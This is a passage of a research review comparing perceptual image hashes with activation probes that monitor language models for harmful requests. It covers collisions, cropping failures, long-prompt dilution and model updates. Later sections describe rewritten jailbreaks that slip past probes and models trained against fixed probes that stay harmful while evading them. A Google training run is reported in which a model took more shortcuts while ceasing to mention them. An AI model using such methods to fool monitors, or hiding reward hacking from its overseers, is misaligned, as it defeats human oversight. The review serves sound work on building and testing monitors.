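All of these attacks stopped after 100 steps at most. Struppek and colleagues needed far more steps on average to forge a NeuralHash match, so an attacker who ran more steps might do better against CertPHash than these attacks did. The proofs against evasion hold for any number of steps, because they cover every change within the limit.

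### What the proof leaves out

A certificate applies to one picture, one network, one limit on the size of changes and one match threshold. Microsoft has not published PhotoDNA's threshold, so Yang and colleagues took theirs from earlier research. With a stricter threshold, a smaller change in the hash would count as evasion, and some of the proofs might fail.

The certificate gives no guarantee above its limit, but some protection may remain. Yang and colleagues trained a version on explicit pictures and celebrity portraits, then tried to alter the portraits to match the explicit pictures. They succeeded for none of the portraits with changes of up to 8/255, for 0.04% at 16/255 and for 21.28% at 32/255. A change of 32/255 is about an eighth of the full range of pixel values, so it will often be visible, but that may not matter to an attacker who only needs the picture to remain recognisable.

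Rotation and cropping fall outside the certificate for a different reason. The limit applies to each pixel position, and rotating a picture moves its contents to new positions. At the edge of a black object against a white wall, shifting the image by one pixel can change some values by the full 255 steps. That is a very large change by the verifier's measure, though a viewer would hardly notice it.

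Yang and colleagues measured how well hashes withstand such edits, but did not prove any guarantees for them. They scored each hash by how reliably it placed an edited copy closer to its original than to a different picture, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Over 16 kinds of edit, CertPHash averaged 0.98, PhotoDNA 0.93, PDQ 0.92 and NeuralHash 0.84. CertPHash was trained on many of these edits. On the explicit pictures and portraits, it scored only 0.76 for mirrored copies. Yang and colleagues tested these edits as accidental changes from ordinary use, and they acknowledge that no fixed set can represent every real-world variation. An attacker could pick the edit a hash handles worst and combine it with calculated changes.

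The photographs were also only 64 by 64 pixels, whereas NeuralHash works at 360 by 360. Yang and colleagues consider their network, which has about 3 million parameters, practical for phones, and they showed that they could train versions with up to 100 million. It is still unknown whether proofs this strong would hold for larger pictures.

Certification suits hash lists in one respect, because an evader has to start from a picture on the list, and whoever compiled the list has had access to that picture. They could run the verifier on every listed image to find which ones an attacker could not disguise with small changes. The operator of an activation monitor does not have the harmful requests in advance. Text also has no obvious equivalent of 8/255, since changing one word can reverse a request's meaning and changing every word can preserve it. One could prove that a probe's score is robust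 to small changes in the activations, but that would not show which wordings produce changes that small.

### DINOHash

*DINOHash* (2025) describes another hash designed to resist attack. It uses adversarial training to harden DINOv2, an openly available network that turns images into features. The hash is meant to recognise AI-generated images, so an attacker might want to evade it to pass one off as a real photograph. Because it relies on adversarial training alone, it does not offer the kind of guarantee that CertPHash does.

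*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) reports that the project's first attempt at adversarial training produced a network that gave every image the same hash. No edit can change such a hash, so it is impossible to evade, but it is useless because every image matches every other. The developers solved the problem by also training the network to stay close to the original, unhardened hash. Yang and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem when they removed the part of their training that keeps the hashes of different images apart, and false matches increased.

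The DINOHash paper also found that neural-network hashes were generally more robust to attack than classifiers, which are networks that assign images to categories. This is consistent with how hashes are matched. Because near matches count, an evader has to change many bits of a hash, whereas a classifier fails as soon as one wrong category scores higher than the right one. A probe is also a classifier and makes a single decision, so in this respect it resembles the less robust kind of detector. However, the comparison included only image classifiers.

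## Do hashes and monitors fail on ordinary inputs?

Both kinds of detector make serious errors even when nobody is trying to fool them. NeuralHash gives some unrelated faces the same code, PhotoDNA stops recognising pictures after fairly small crops, and some probes miss nearly every harmful request inside a very long prompt. These failures share only some causes. Many probe errors are easier to repair because the activations often still contain what the probe missed, whereas a hash code leaves out information that no later step can recover.

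### Different faces with the same code

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel searched for natural collisions in NeuralHash by hashing two sets of 202,599 ordinary photographs. One set showed no people, and the other consisted of celebrity portraits from the public CelebA collection. They also made four blurred versions of the portraits, because people who share illegal images may blur faces to hide an abuser's identity. When two pictures had the same code, they looked at both and counted a false match only if the pictures were clearly different.

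The pictures without people produced no false matches. The unblurred portraits produced 12, each between two different faces, and the first appeared after about 2^16 images (roughly 70,000). An ideal 96-bit hash would need about 2^48 images to produce a false match. Among heavily blurred portraits, the first false match came after about 3,100 images, and 588 pictures shared a code with a different picture.

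A first collision near 2^16 images is consistent with a hash that has about 32 independent bits. If a hash has n independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, any two images match with probability 1/2^n, so the first match should appear when there are about 2^n pairs. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images (2^16 images form about 2^31 pairs), so this takes about 2^(n/2) images. That is 2^48 images for n = 96 and 2^16 for n = 32.

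The total number of collisions gives nearly the same answer as the timing of the first one, which depends partly on luck. The 202,599 portraits form about 20.5 billion pairs, of which 12 matched, or one in 1.7 billion (about one in 2^30.7). Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also estimate that NeuralHash has 30.7 effective bits for unblurred faces.

Part of the loss comes from uneven bits, which take one value more often than the other. If a bit equals 1 with probability p, two pictures agree on it with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 50% when p is 0.5 but 68% when p is 0.8, so an uneven bit is less useful for telling pictures apart. The researchers calculated from the measured frequencies that unevenness alone would lower the number of pictures needed for a first collision only from 2^48 to about 2^43.5. Correlation between bits, which is also common for faces, must account for most of the remaining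 gap.

Portraits may have this effect because NeuralHash's random planes seldom separate points that are close together. Two pictures whose features are at right angles have a 1 in 2^96 chance of getting the same code, but the chance rises to about 1 in 4,000 if the features are only 15° apart. If the network places most portraits in one small region, some planes will miss that region almost entirely, which makes their bits uneven, and others will cut it in similar places, which makes their bits correlated. Nobody has tested this explanation on NeuralHash's features, since Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel treated the hash as a black box.

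Even a hash with 40 effective bits would have only about a 2% chance of producing a match among 20.5 billion pairs, so the lack of false matches among the other pictures doesn't show that NeuralHash has 96 effective bits for them.

A scanner compares each upload only with the listed images, so the practical effect depends on the list. At the measured rate, a list of 300,000 similar portraits would match about 1 in 5,700 new portraits. Real lists and photo libraries are more varied than CelebA, which mostly shows celebrities from the front, so the true rate may be much lower. The researchers asked organisations that hold illegal images about testing on them, but had received no positive response when they submitted their paper.

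Apple's plan also guarded against isolated errors: its engineers spoke of requiring about 30 matches before anyone looked at an account. This works best if false matches are independent. Someone with hundreds of similar portraits of the same child might get several false matches from one chance resemblance.

Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their NeuralHash results. The newer version of NeuralHash on Macs also produced 12 false matches among unblurred portraits, and more than 1,000 among heavily blurred ones, compared with 270 for the older version.

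### Copies that hashes miss

NeuralHash also fails to match many pictures that look the same. CelebA contains at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash missed 64.7% of them when the faces were unblurred. (Their published counts, 1,559 matches out of 4,629, give a miss rate of 66.3%.) When they blurred only the faces, the miss rate rose to 77.3%.

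These figures count only exact matches. A system that allowed a few bits to differ would miss fewer copies but produce more false matches. The near-duplicates include identical copies, filtered copies, and pictures of the same person in a very similar pose. Some of the pictures in similar poses may be separate photographs taken moments apart, and it is debatable whether a tool for finding copies of one photograph should match those.

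PhotoDNA compares codes by distance to allow for small differences between images, but it performs poorly on cropped images. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) tested it on 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, each 400 pixels along its longer side. The crops removed rows from the top and columns from the left. The table shows how many altered copies stayed within a distance of 150 of the original, which is the strictest threshold in the range Steinebach considers a good compromise.

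| Change to the picture | Copies still recognised |
|---|---|
| Heavy compression | 98.7% |
| Shrinking to half size | 98.7% |
| Removing 1 row and 1 column | 98.65% |
| Removing 4 rows and 4 columns | 96.25% |
| Removing 9 rows and 9 columns | 16.45% |
| Removing 19 rows and 19 columns | 0% |

The last crop removes less than 5% of the longer side. A person tidying the edge of a photograph could easily remove more than that without trying to avoid detection. Loosening the threshold helps only a little. Even at a distance of 300, PhotoDNA recognised just 38% of these copies, and at that threshold some different photographs in the set also matched each other.

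The cause seems to be PhotoDNA's fixed grid. According to Steinebach, PhotoDNA shrinks each picture to 26 by 26 pixels, divides it into 36 overlapping squares and measures the edges in each. One pixel of the shrunken picture covers about 15 pixels of a 400-pixel original. Removing 19 rows and columns therefore shifts the content near that corner by more than one pixel of the shrunken picture, which moves edges into different squares. Compression blurs edges slightly but doesn't move them.

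This also means the share of the picture removed matters more than the number of pixels removed. In a second test with 40,000 photographs, most of them 640 pixels long, about 87% stayed within a distance of 150 after losing nine rows and columns. The same grid makes PhotoDNA weak against mirroring and rotation, although Microsoft announced an update for both in 2023.

PhotoDNA makes false matches too. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found them between unrelated faces, at rates that depend heavily on the threshold. When Steinebach compared different photographs, those with the closest codes tended to come from the same series, such as shots of the same giraffes with their heads in different positions. A hash that ignores small edits will also tend to ignore small differences between separate photographs.

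### How a probe combines its scores

Kramár and colleagues wanted to know how well probes work on inputs unlike their training data. They trained cyberattack probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set was almost entirely short prompts. It had 1,928 attacks, 1,206 harmless prompts and 41 conversations in which an attack developed over several turns.

The tests included prompts of up to about a million tokens, which the researchers made by adding code from public software projects to short requests. They left out long attack prompts whose harmful request had also appeared in training.

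The probes differ mainly in how they turn the scores of individual tokens into one result:

- A mean-pooled linear probe averages the scores over the whole prompt, giving every token equal weight.
- An attention probe also averages, but it learns to give some tokens more weight. The weight of token j is exp(uⱼ) / (exp(u₁) + … + exp(uₙ)), where uⱼ is a second learned score for how much that token matters. The weights of all n tokens add up to 1.
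- A MultiMax probe uses several scoring rules, takes the highest token score under each rule and adds them up.
- The selected design calculates an attention-weighted average within every run of ten neighbouring tokens, then uses the highest of those averages.

All except the linear probe first pass each token's activations through a small neural network.

Averaging token scores can make a probe miss a harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose each token in the passage scores 8, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above 0. A prompt of 200 tokens, half of them harmful, averages 3.5 and sets off the alarm. If the same 100 harmful tokens are in a prompt of a million tokens, the average falls to about −0.999 and the alarm doesn't go off.

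An attention probe works on longer prompts but can eventually fail in the same way. Suppose it gives each harmful token 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. In the short prompt, the harmful passage gets 99.9% of the weight, and the result is nearly 8. The long prompt has so many ordinary tokens that the harmful passage gets only about 9% of the weight, and the result is about −0.2. The highest ten-token average is 8 in both prompts.

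### Long prompts, conversations and security questions

The table shows how Kramár and colleagues' detectors did when nobody had disguised the requests.

| Detector | Attacks missed in very long prompts | Harmless very long prompts flagged | Attacks missed in conversations | Harmless security conversations flagged | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 8.20% | 11.41% |
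| Linear probe, peak of a running average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 75.41% | 16.78% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.28% | 10.07% |
| Selected design | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 11.48% | 6.71% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 4.92% | 7.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as text monitor | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 19.67% | 14.09% |

The averaging probes worked reasonably well on short prompts, where the mean-pooled linear probe missed 13.69% of attacks and the attention probe missed 9.98%, but both were nearly useless on very long prompts. Developers who tested only on short prompts would not have discovered this.

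Judging by the published percentages, the test sets contained about 231 long attack prompts, 149 harmless security questions and 61 harmless security conversations. With samples this small, differences of a few percentage points between detectors mean little, but the gap between 88% and 3% is too large to be chance.

Relying on the highest score instead risks false alarms on long prompts. A prompt of a million tokens contains about a million runs of ten tokens. If each run independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, the probe would flag about 63% of harmless prompts of that length. One MultiMax version missed none of the attacks in very long prompts but flagged 82% of harmless prompts of similar length.

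Errors on conversations were harder to fix. The attack conversations began harmlessly and became openly malicious over several turns. The selected design missed about a quarter of them, roughly twice as many as the text monitor. The linear probe with a running average missed far fewer, but it flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security. The probes were trained on only 41 attack conversations, which may partly explain these errors.

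The false alarms on harmless security questions are this study's closest equivalent to natural collisions. Nobody altered these questions to trigger the probe, yet their scores fell on the same side of the threshold as those of real attacks. The selected design flagged 6.71% of the harmless security questions, about ten times its 0.7% rate on ordinary coding prompts. The researchers deliberately chose thresholds that allowed some of these errors.

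A harmless security question may really resemble an attack, whereas two faces with colliding hashes visibly belong to different people. If a student and a criminal ask about the same software flaw in the same words, no detector that reads only the question can tell them apart. The text monitor flagged even more harmless security questions than the selected probe did.

### What repaired the long-prompt failure

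Kramár and colleagues found two remedies. One was to include long prompts in the training data, which cut the attention probe's miss rate from 87.88% to 1.34%. This made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for so many tokens don't fit in the processors' memory and the researchers had to build a system to move them in and out.

The other remedy was to change how the probe combines its scores. The selected design was trained without long prompts and still missed only 3.03% of the attacks. Its overall weighted error was 2.64%, close to the 2.38% of the attention probe trained on long prompts. It needed no extra training, but it flagged 1.23% of harmless very long prompts, whereas the ordinary attention probe flagged none.

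Designing a better probe helped far more than retraining the same one. Training each design 100 times from different random starting points and keeping the version that did best on separate validation data typically gave less than a thirteenth of the gain from replacing the mean-pooled linear probe with the best design.

Ordinary attention probes did slightly better than the selected design on public classification tasks where the training and test data were alike. The selected design looks for the most suspicious short passage, which suits finding a harmful request buried in a long document but may suit other tasks less well.

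### Typing mistakes and unfamiliar data

Small changes can also disrupt a probe that reads the activations in only one place. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) studied ordinary typing mistakes. They trained a linear probe to recognise malicious messages from the activations of the open model Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message. They used 168,440 messages from 29 public datasets.

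At a 1% false positive rate, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious messages when they were typed cleanly and 85.4% after the researchers added about three slips per message, such as a wrong letter or a misplaced capital. The model still interpreted the requests correctly. In a separate check on three models, which also included much heavier errors, a language model judged that the meaning had survived in 94.6% of cases.

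The slips reduced the probe's accuracy so much because they were close to the position it reads. A mistyped token rotated the activations at its own position by 43° to 56° on average, but less than 15% of that effect remained about ten tokens later. A more complex probe at the same position lost just as much accuracy, while probes that read the whole message lost at most half a percentage point.

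Typing errors can degrade even a probe that reads the whole message. When David and colleagues put an error in every second word, far more than most people make, a probe that averaged evenly over all tokens lost about 17 percentage points, while attention and MultiMax probes lost about 4. Errors at this level also changed many of the model's replies, so the test can't show that the probes alone were at fault.

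The most effective repair for the single-position probe was to read the activations further from the typing mistakes. The researchers added about 30 fixed tokens after the user's message, read the activations at the end of those tokens, and removed the tokens before the model answered. With a probe trained for that position, typing mistakes caused a loss of only 0.6 percentage points, compared with 3.7 points when the original probe was trained on messages with typing mistakes. The extra tokens added less than 4 milliseconds for a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds when the model handled 32 requests at once.

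Unfamiliar data caused a much larger drop than typing mistakes. David and colleagues also trained probes on 28 of the datasets and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset. On the seven datasets that contained both malicious and harmless messages, the single-position probe caught only 38.9% of clean malicious messages at a 1% false positive rate. Adding the fixed tokens raised this to 47.2%. The 97.4% figure came from new messages in familiar datasets, so it is weak evidence of how the probe would do on messages from a new source.

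### When the model changes

A probe can also fail on the same inputs if the model changes. A probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one particular model, and companies often modify a model after training a probe for it.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested unchanged linear probes after 12 kinds of update to two open models. Each probe was meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, or requests that a model should refuse. The paper measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

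Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning (further training) lowered it by that much in 43% to 54% of tests, and in nearly 14% the AUROC fell below 0.70. Probes for personal information degraded most.

The information was usually still in the updated models' activations. When Duan trained new probes on them in 42 cases, the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Fine-tuning had mostly moved the direction that the old probes relied on. Another repair, which needed no labels, ran the same texts through both versions of the model and learned to translate the new activations into the old form. It succeeded in all 111 cases that needed repair, though the standard was lenient and counted recovering half the loss as success. Probes for personal information did better, returning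 almost exactly to their original accuracy.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tried to use a probe trained on one model to monitor an entirely different one. Activations from two models don't correspond number by number, and the models may not have the same number of activations. They therefore chose 300 to 600 example texts, called anchors, and ran them through both models. They then described each new input by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors. A probe trained on these angles in one model can take the corresponding angles from another as input.

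Probes transferred to other models kept, on average, at least 85% of their advantage over guessing in each type of task. For safety monitoring, probes had an average AUROC of 0.912 on the model they were trained on and 0.850 on other models. Guessing gives 0.5, so the advantage fell from 0.412 to 0.350, which is 85% of the original. This suggests that different models organise information about harmful content in partly similar ways.

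The averages include some complete failures. Probes that predicted whether a model would solve a maths problem scored only 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, although a probe trained directly on that model scored about 0.785. Probes could also perform poorly when both the model and the dataset changed. Those trained on curated safety prompts scored 0.651 on real conversations with a different model, compared with 0.796 in the opposite direction. The first score may be lower because the real conversations tended to be further from the anchors.

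AUROC also makes transferred probes look more useful than they would be in practice, because it averages over all thresholds. Bakker and Louizos found larger losses at a false positive rate of 10%. Even that rate is 200 times the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's system flagged in its trial.

### How far do the failures share a cause?

The closest parallel is between PhotoDNA's trouble with cropping and the single-position probe's trouble with typing mistakes. These changes hardly matter to a person, but they have a large effect on both detectors because each depends on where it measures. A crop moves edges into different squares of PhotoDNA's grid, and a typing mistake near the end of a message changes the activations where the probe reads them.

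Both technologies also produce more false positives at scale. NeuralHash produces more false matches as the number of possible pairs grows, and a probe that acts on the highest score in a prompt is more likely to raise a false alarm when the prompt is longer. An error rate that looks negligible for one comparison or token can become serious over a billion comparisons or a million tokens.

But the main failures have different causes. NeuralHash's false matches arise because the code doesn't contain enough information to separate some faces. The averaging probes failed on long prompts because harmless text outweighed a signal that was still present. Hashes aren't diluted in this way, since they compute one code for the whole picture and compare it directly.

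It is unclear whether distribution shift explains NeuralHash's errors on faces, because Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel did not examine which pictures Apple used to train the network. Its training set may have contained too few faces, or the network may give similar portraits similar hashes because Apple trained it to ignore small differences. PhotoDNA involves no training, so its weakness to cropping comes from its design.

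This affects what developers can do about the errors. If two faces have the same NeuralHash code, no processing of the code can tell them apart. Apple would need a new hash, and whoever holds the original images would have to recompute every code on the list. A probe's developers can often read the activations differently, as with the design selected for Gemini and the repairs after fine-tuning. Harmless security questions are an exception, because the activations can't reveal a purpose the user never expressed.

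Probes need testing more often than hashes, though. A hash doesn't change until its developer replaces it, so researchers can measure its errors once for each kind of picture. A probe's errors can change whenever the company fine-tunes the model, and Duan warns that nobody will notice a drop in accuracy unless they retest the probe.

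## Does deliberate evasion carry over to activation monitors?

Deliberate evasion carries over to activation monitors at least in part. When a language model reworded requests for help with cyberattacks to hide their purpose, the probe design that Google DeepMind selected missed 42% of the reworded requests. This evasion method changed only the wording, whereas the strongest attacks on hashes used gradients. Monitors can also fail in a way that hashes don't, because training can change the monitored model until a probe no longer works.

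The evidence differs for each source of pressure:

| Source of pressure | What changes | What the attacker or process has to go on | Nearest case in hashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of a commercial chatbot | The prompt | Replies and refusals | Someone who edits pictures without access to the hash |
| Person with a copy of the model | The prompt | Activations and gradients, and perhaps the probe | Someone who extracts NeuralHash from a Mac |
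| Training process | The model's weights | Whatever the training rewards or penalises | None |

### Known jailbreaks and rewritten requests

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get an answer that a model's developers trained it to refuse. Kramár and colleagues tested their detectors on two kinds. For the first, they applied publicly available techniques that alter any request in a set way to their plain cyberattack prompts, which produced 17,108 test prompts. For the second, a language model wrote a new prompt for each attack to disguise what the user wanted, which produced 431 test prompts. The researchers used neither kind to train the probes or set their thresholds, so both tests measure how well the detectors work on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

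| Detector | Plain attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.69% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Linear probe, peak of a running average | 11.37% | 2.95% | 14.15% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
| Selected design | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Selected design, scores combined as in MultiMax | 8.12% | 3.58% | 22.97% |
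| Gemini 2.5 Flash as text monitor | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as text monitor | 16.01% | 10.64% | 33.87% |

The selected probe detected attacks more easily when they used known jailbreaks, missing 2.41% of those attacks compared with 8.58% of the plain ones. This may be because a jailbreak that treats every request alike often leaves the request largely intact and adds unusual text around it. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about the same share of attacks with and without the jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues also cite earlier research in which probes were a stronger defence than language models against requests written in cipher.

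Rewriting the attacks reversed the detectors' ranking. The selected probe missed 183 of the 431 rewritten attacks, about five times its miss rate on plain ones, while Flash missed 89. The two had missed the same share of plain attacks, so the gap reflects how they handle rewriting rather than a general difference in accuracy. With 431 prompts, chance could easily move either miss rate by four or five percentage points, but it is very unlikely to explain a 22-point gap.

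The probe may have done worse because the attacks in its training data were mostly direct requests, so it may have relied partly on their wording. A text monitor can infer the request behind a prompt, although Flash still missed a fifth of the rewritten attacks and Pro missed a third.

However, some probes missed fewer than 42% of the rewritten attacks. When the researchers combined the selected design's scores as a MultiMax probe does, it missed 23%, close to Flash's figure. It also flagged 12.75% of harmless security questions, compared with 6.71% for the selected version, so some of the improvement may have come from raising more alarms. The linear probe with a running average missed fewer rewritten attacks than either Gemini model, but it flagged three-quarters of harmless security conversations. Another MultiMax version missed only 3.94% of the rewritten attacks but flagged 70% of those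 conversations.

We can't tell from these figures whether rewriting removed the signs of harm from the activations or only weakened them until the score fell below the threshold. A better probe could find signs that were only weakened. If they were removed, the operator would need a different kind of detector, or would have to wait for the model's reply to reveal the harm.

### How much the rewriting test shows

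The prompts in the "adaptive red teaming" test set adapted to the detectors less than the name suggests. Kramár and colleagues first built a method that revised each prompt repeatedly after learning whether it had succeeded. It did not do significantly better than a single rewrite, so they used the single rewrite. They also ran an automated search for better instructions to give the rewriting model. Early runs sometimes produced prompts that crashed the servers, because the scoring counted a missing reply as a success. They then changed the scoring to count it as a failure.

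To make sure rewriting had not made the requests harmless, Kramár and colleagues had an automatic grader confirm that the model's response was harmful. This check does not show whether the response was as useful to an attacker as an answer to the original request would have been.

The success rate of an attack on the live service could also be higher or lower than the miss rate. An attacker may have to get past other defences, such as the model's training to refuse and any check on its reply, but can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 42% chance of getting past the probe, the chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed is 81%. For Flash, the three-attempt figure would be 50%. Real attempts are not independent, since a probe that catches one version of a request will tend to catch similar ones. Each failure also raises an alarm, which could lead the company to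 close the account.

Kramár and colleagues write that their probing techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and they cite research arguing that achieving such a reduction is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Almost every detector they tested missed more than 1% of even the known jailbreaks, although they suspect that mislabelled prompts account for some of the errors.

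Rewriting a prompt is most like rotating or mirroring a picture, because the change is obvious to anyone who sees both versions and requires no access to the detector. Edits like these already break many hash matches, so this simple form of evasion does carry over. The rewriting test cannot show whether the gradient attacks also carry over. Some known jailbreaks came from research that used gradients, but the researchers were trying to make a model comply with a request, not to get past a probe. The 42% is therefore not an upper limit on what a better-informed attacker could achieve, and it can't be compared directly with the near-perfect success of white-box attacks on NeuralHash.

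### With a copy of the model

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it with white-box access to its activations. People who run the model themselves don't need to evade a monitor, because they can run it without one. Evasion matters when a company offers the same model as a monitored service, because an attacker could first study a private copy.

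*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that earlier published work defeated activation monitors by optimising against them. The cases it describes involve training the model, not altering prompts.

A copy of the model helps an attacker less than a copy of NeuralHash does. Researchers who extracted NeuralHash could compute the code for any image and lacked only the list of codes that would count as matches. Published model weights let an attacker compute activations, but they don't include a probe or threshold that the company keeps private. The company may also have fine-tuned its own version, which Duan found can move the directions that probes rely on, so calculations on the public version might be wrong for the one in use. Even with accurate calculations, the attacker still has to find real words that produce the intended activations.

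### When training changes the model

Training can lead a model to evade a monitor even if nobody writes a deceptive prompt. Suppose a developer penalises a model during training whenever a probe detects harm. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer producing harmful answers, or by producing the same answers with activations that fall on the harmless side of the probe's boundary. The penalty is equally low in both cases, so training may produce either result.

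Training a model against a probe has no counterpart in hashing, because a hash checks finished image files, not the output of a system that someone is training to evade it. It also differs from the ordinary loss of accuracy after a model update. Duan fine-tuned models without reference to the probes, so any loss of probe accuracy was a side effect. A penalty based on a probe's score pushes the activations specifically towards the region where that probe does not flag them.

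*Alignment via Training Against Probes* compared fixed probes with probes that the researchers kept updating. Its tests on harmful requests used a version of Llama 3 8B with its tendency to refuse removed and a version of Mistral 7B with no built-in moderation. Training against fixed probes left the models' answers highly harmful, both with one linear probe and with 16 non-linear ones.

When the researchers instead adjusted the probes after each model update, using the same 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers as before, the models became substantially less harmful. The versions selected for further tests kept at least 95% of their original performance on general tasks. The models still rarely refused, but they often treated a harmful request as a harmless one. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the retrained Llama model took "bomb" as slang for a delicious dish and gave a recipe for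 chicken fajitas.

Harm remained detectable after training against updated probes. New linear probes, trained on the finished models, separated harmful from harmless text about as well as probes trained on the original models. The same was true for dishonesty in a third model, Qwen3-14B. The paper presents this as evidence against a rule that developers should never train on signals from inside a model. The experiments covered only two traits, on models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so larger models might behave differently.

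The result for fixed probes is more worrying for a company that already uses a probe. If the company trains a model against its probe and then monitors the model with the same probe, a low score may mean that the model behaves better or only that its activations have changed. The company would need to examine the model's answers or train a new probe to tell which.

### A misapplied penalty at Google

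A training accident at Google had a similar effect on a different kind of monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

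This evidence concerns written reasoning, not activations, so it can't show that the same penalty would have made a probe fail. A model might stop writing about a shortcut while its activations still reveal it.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The 61% refers to how often words associated with shortcuts appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. A monitor that looked for those words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

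Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and left about 11 unmentioned. If the number of shortcuts grew by 26%, in line with the signs of them in the solutions, the model would take 126 by the end and leave about 46 unmentioned, roughly four times as many as at the start.

The penalty seems to have caused the change, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. Google cited the accident to illustrate why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Like a penalty based on a fixed probe, this one acted on a sign of the behaviour, and training could remove the sign without removing the behaviour.

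### Are there guarantees for probes?

No one appears to have published a certificate for activation probes comparable to CertPHash's proofs for images. Guarantees do exist for text, where interest in proving that safety checks withstand hostile prompts dates to at least *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023). *CluCERT* (2025) seeks to certify language models against changes to individual words.

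*CluCERT* uses randomised smoothing. It makes many random variants of a text by masking some words and replacing them with words of similar meaning, then classifies each variant and takes the most common answer. Changing a few words of the original can affect only some of the variants, so if a large enough majority gave the same answer, the result cannot change.

A simpler version that only hides words shows how the proof works. Suppose the program hides each word with 90% probability, and an attacker replaces two words. Both replaced words are hidden in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the variants, so the attack doesn't change those variants. The classifier's answer can change for at most the other 19%. If it originally called 95% of the variants harmful, it must still call at least 76% harmful, whichever two words the attacker replaced.

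If the attacker replaces 20 words, only about 12% of the variants hide all of them, and the proof no longer guarantees anything. The rewritten prompts that defeated Google DeepMind's probe were new compositions, so a guarantee for a few changed words would not have covered them.

Smoothing would also remove much of a probe's advantage in compute. The model would have to process each random variant of a prompt to produce its activations, so a vote over 100 variants would mean processing 100 extra prompts. The company would also have to repeat the work whenever it trained the model further.

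## What changes when the threshold is known or moved?

Someone who knows a detector's threshold only has to get just past it. The defender can move the threshold to catch more evasion, but this also flags more harmless content. With perceptual hashes, the evader's work grows slowly as the threshold moves, while the number of false alarms can grow a thousandfold. The same trade-off applies to activation monitors. Because attacks are rare, even a good probe can produce hundreds of false alarms for every attack it catches.

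### Why moving the line costs the defender more

A platform might treat two images as a match when their 64-bit hashes differ in at most 6 bits. An evader who knows this threshold can stop altering the picture once 7 bits have changed, but one who doesn't has to guess and will probably alter it more than necessary. If the platform raises the threshold to 14 bits, the evader has to change 15, about twice as many.

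As the threshold rises, the number of codes that count as a match grows much faster than the number of bits an evader must change. About 83 million codes lie within 6 bits of any given code, 184 billion within 10 bits and 65 trillion within 14 bits. Raising the threshold from 6 to 14 bits therefore roughly doubles the number of bits an evader must change, but it also makes the set of codes that a harmless picture could match by accident nearly 800,000 times as large. Real photographs aren't spread evenly over the possible codes, so the actual increase in false matches is smaller, though still large.

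To evade a probe, an attacker has to bring the score just below the threshold, and the defender can respond by lowering the threshold. The lower threshold also flags harmless requests that score between the new threshold and the old one. Developers have to measure how many there are, because no formula gives that number in advance.

### Five hashes at three thresholds

Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) measured both sides of this trade-off for five hashes in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*. aHash records which parts of a tiny grey copy of the picture are brighter than average, and dHash records where brightness rises from one column to the next. pHash and PDQ break the picture into wave-like patterns and keep the broad ones. "pHash continuous" is pHash without its last step, so it outputs 64 ordinary numbers instead of bits.

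The researchers used about 1.18 million ImageNet photographs, after removing duplicates and pictures with faces. In each of ten runs, 100,000 photographs served as the list of known images and 500,000 others as harmless uploads. The researchers then tried to disguise 1,000 of the listed pictures. Their main attack was black-box, but they assumed the attacker knew the threshold and how the system measured distance.

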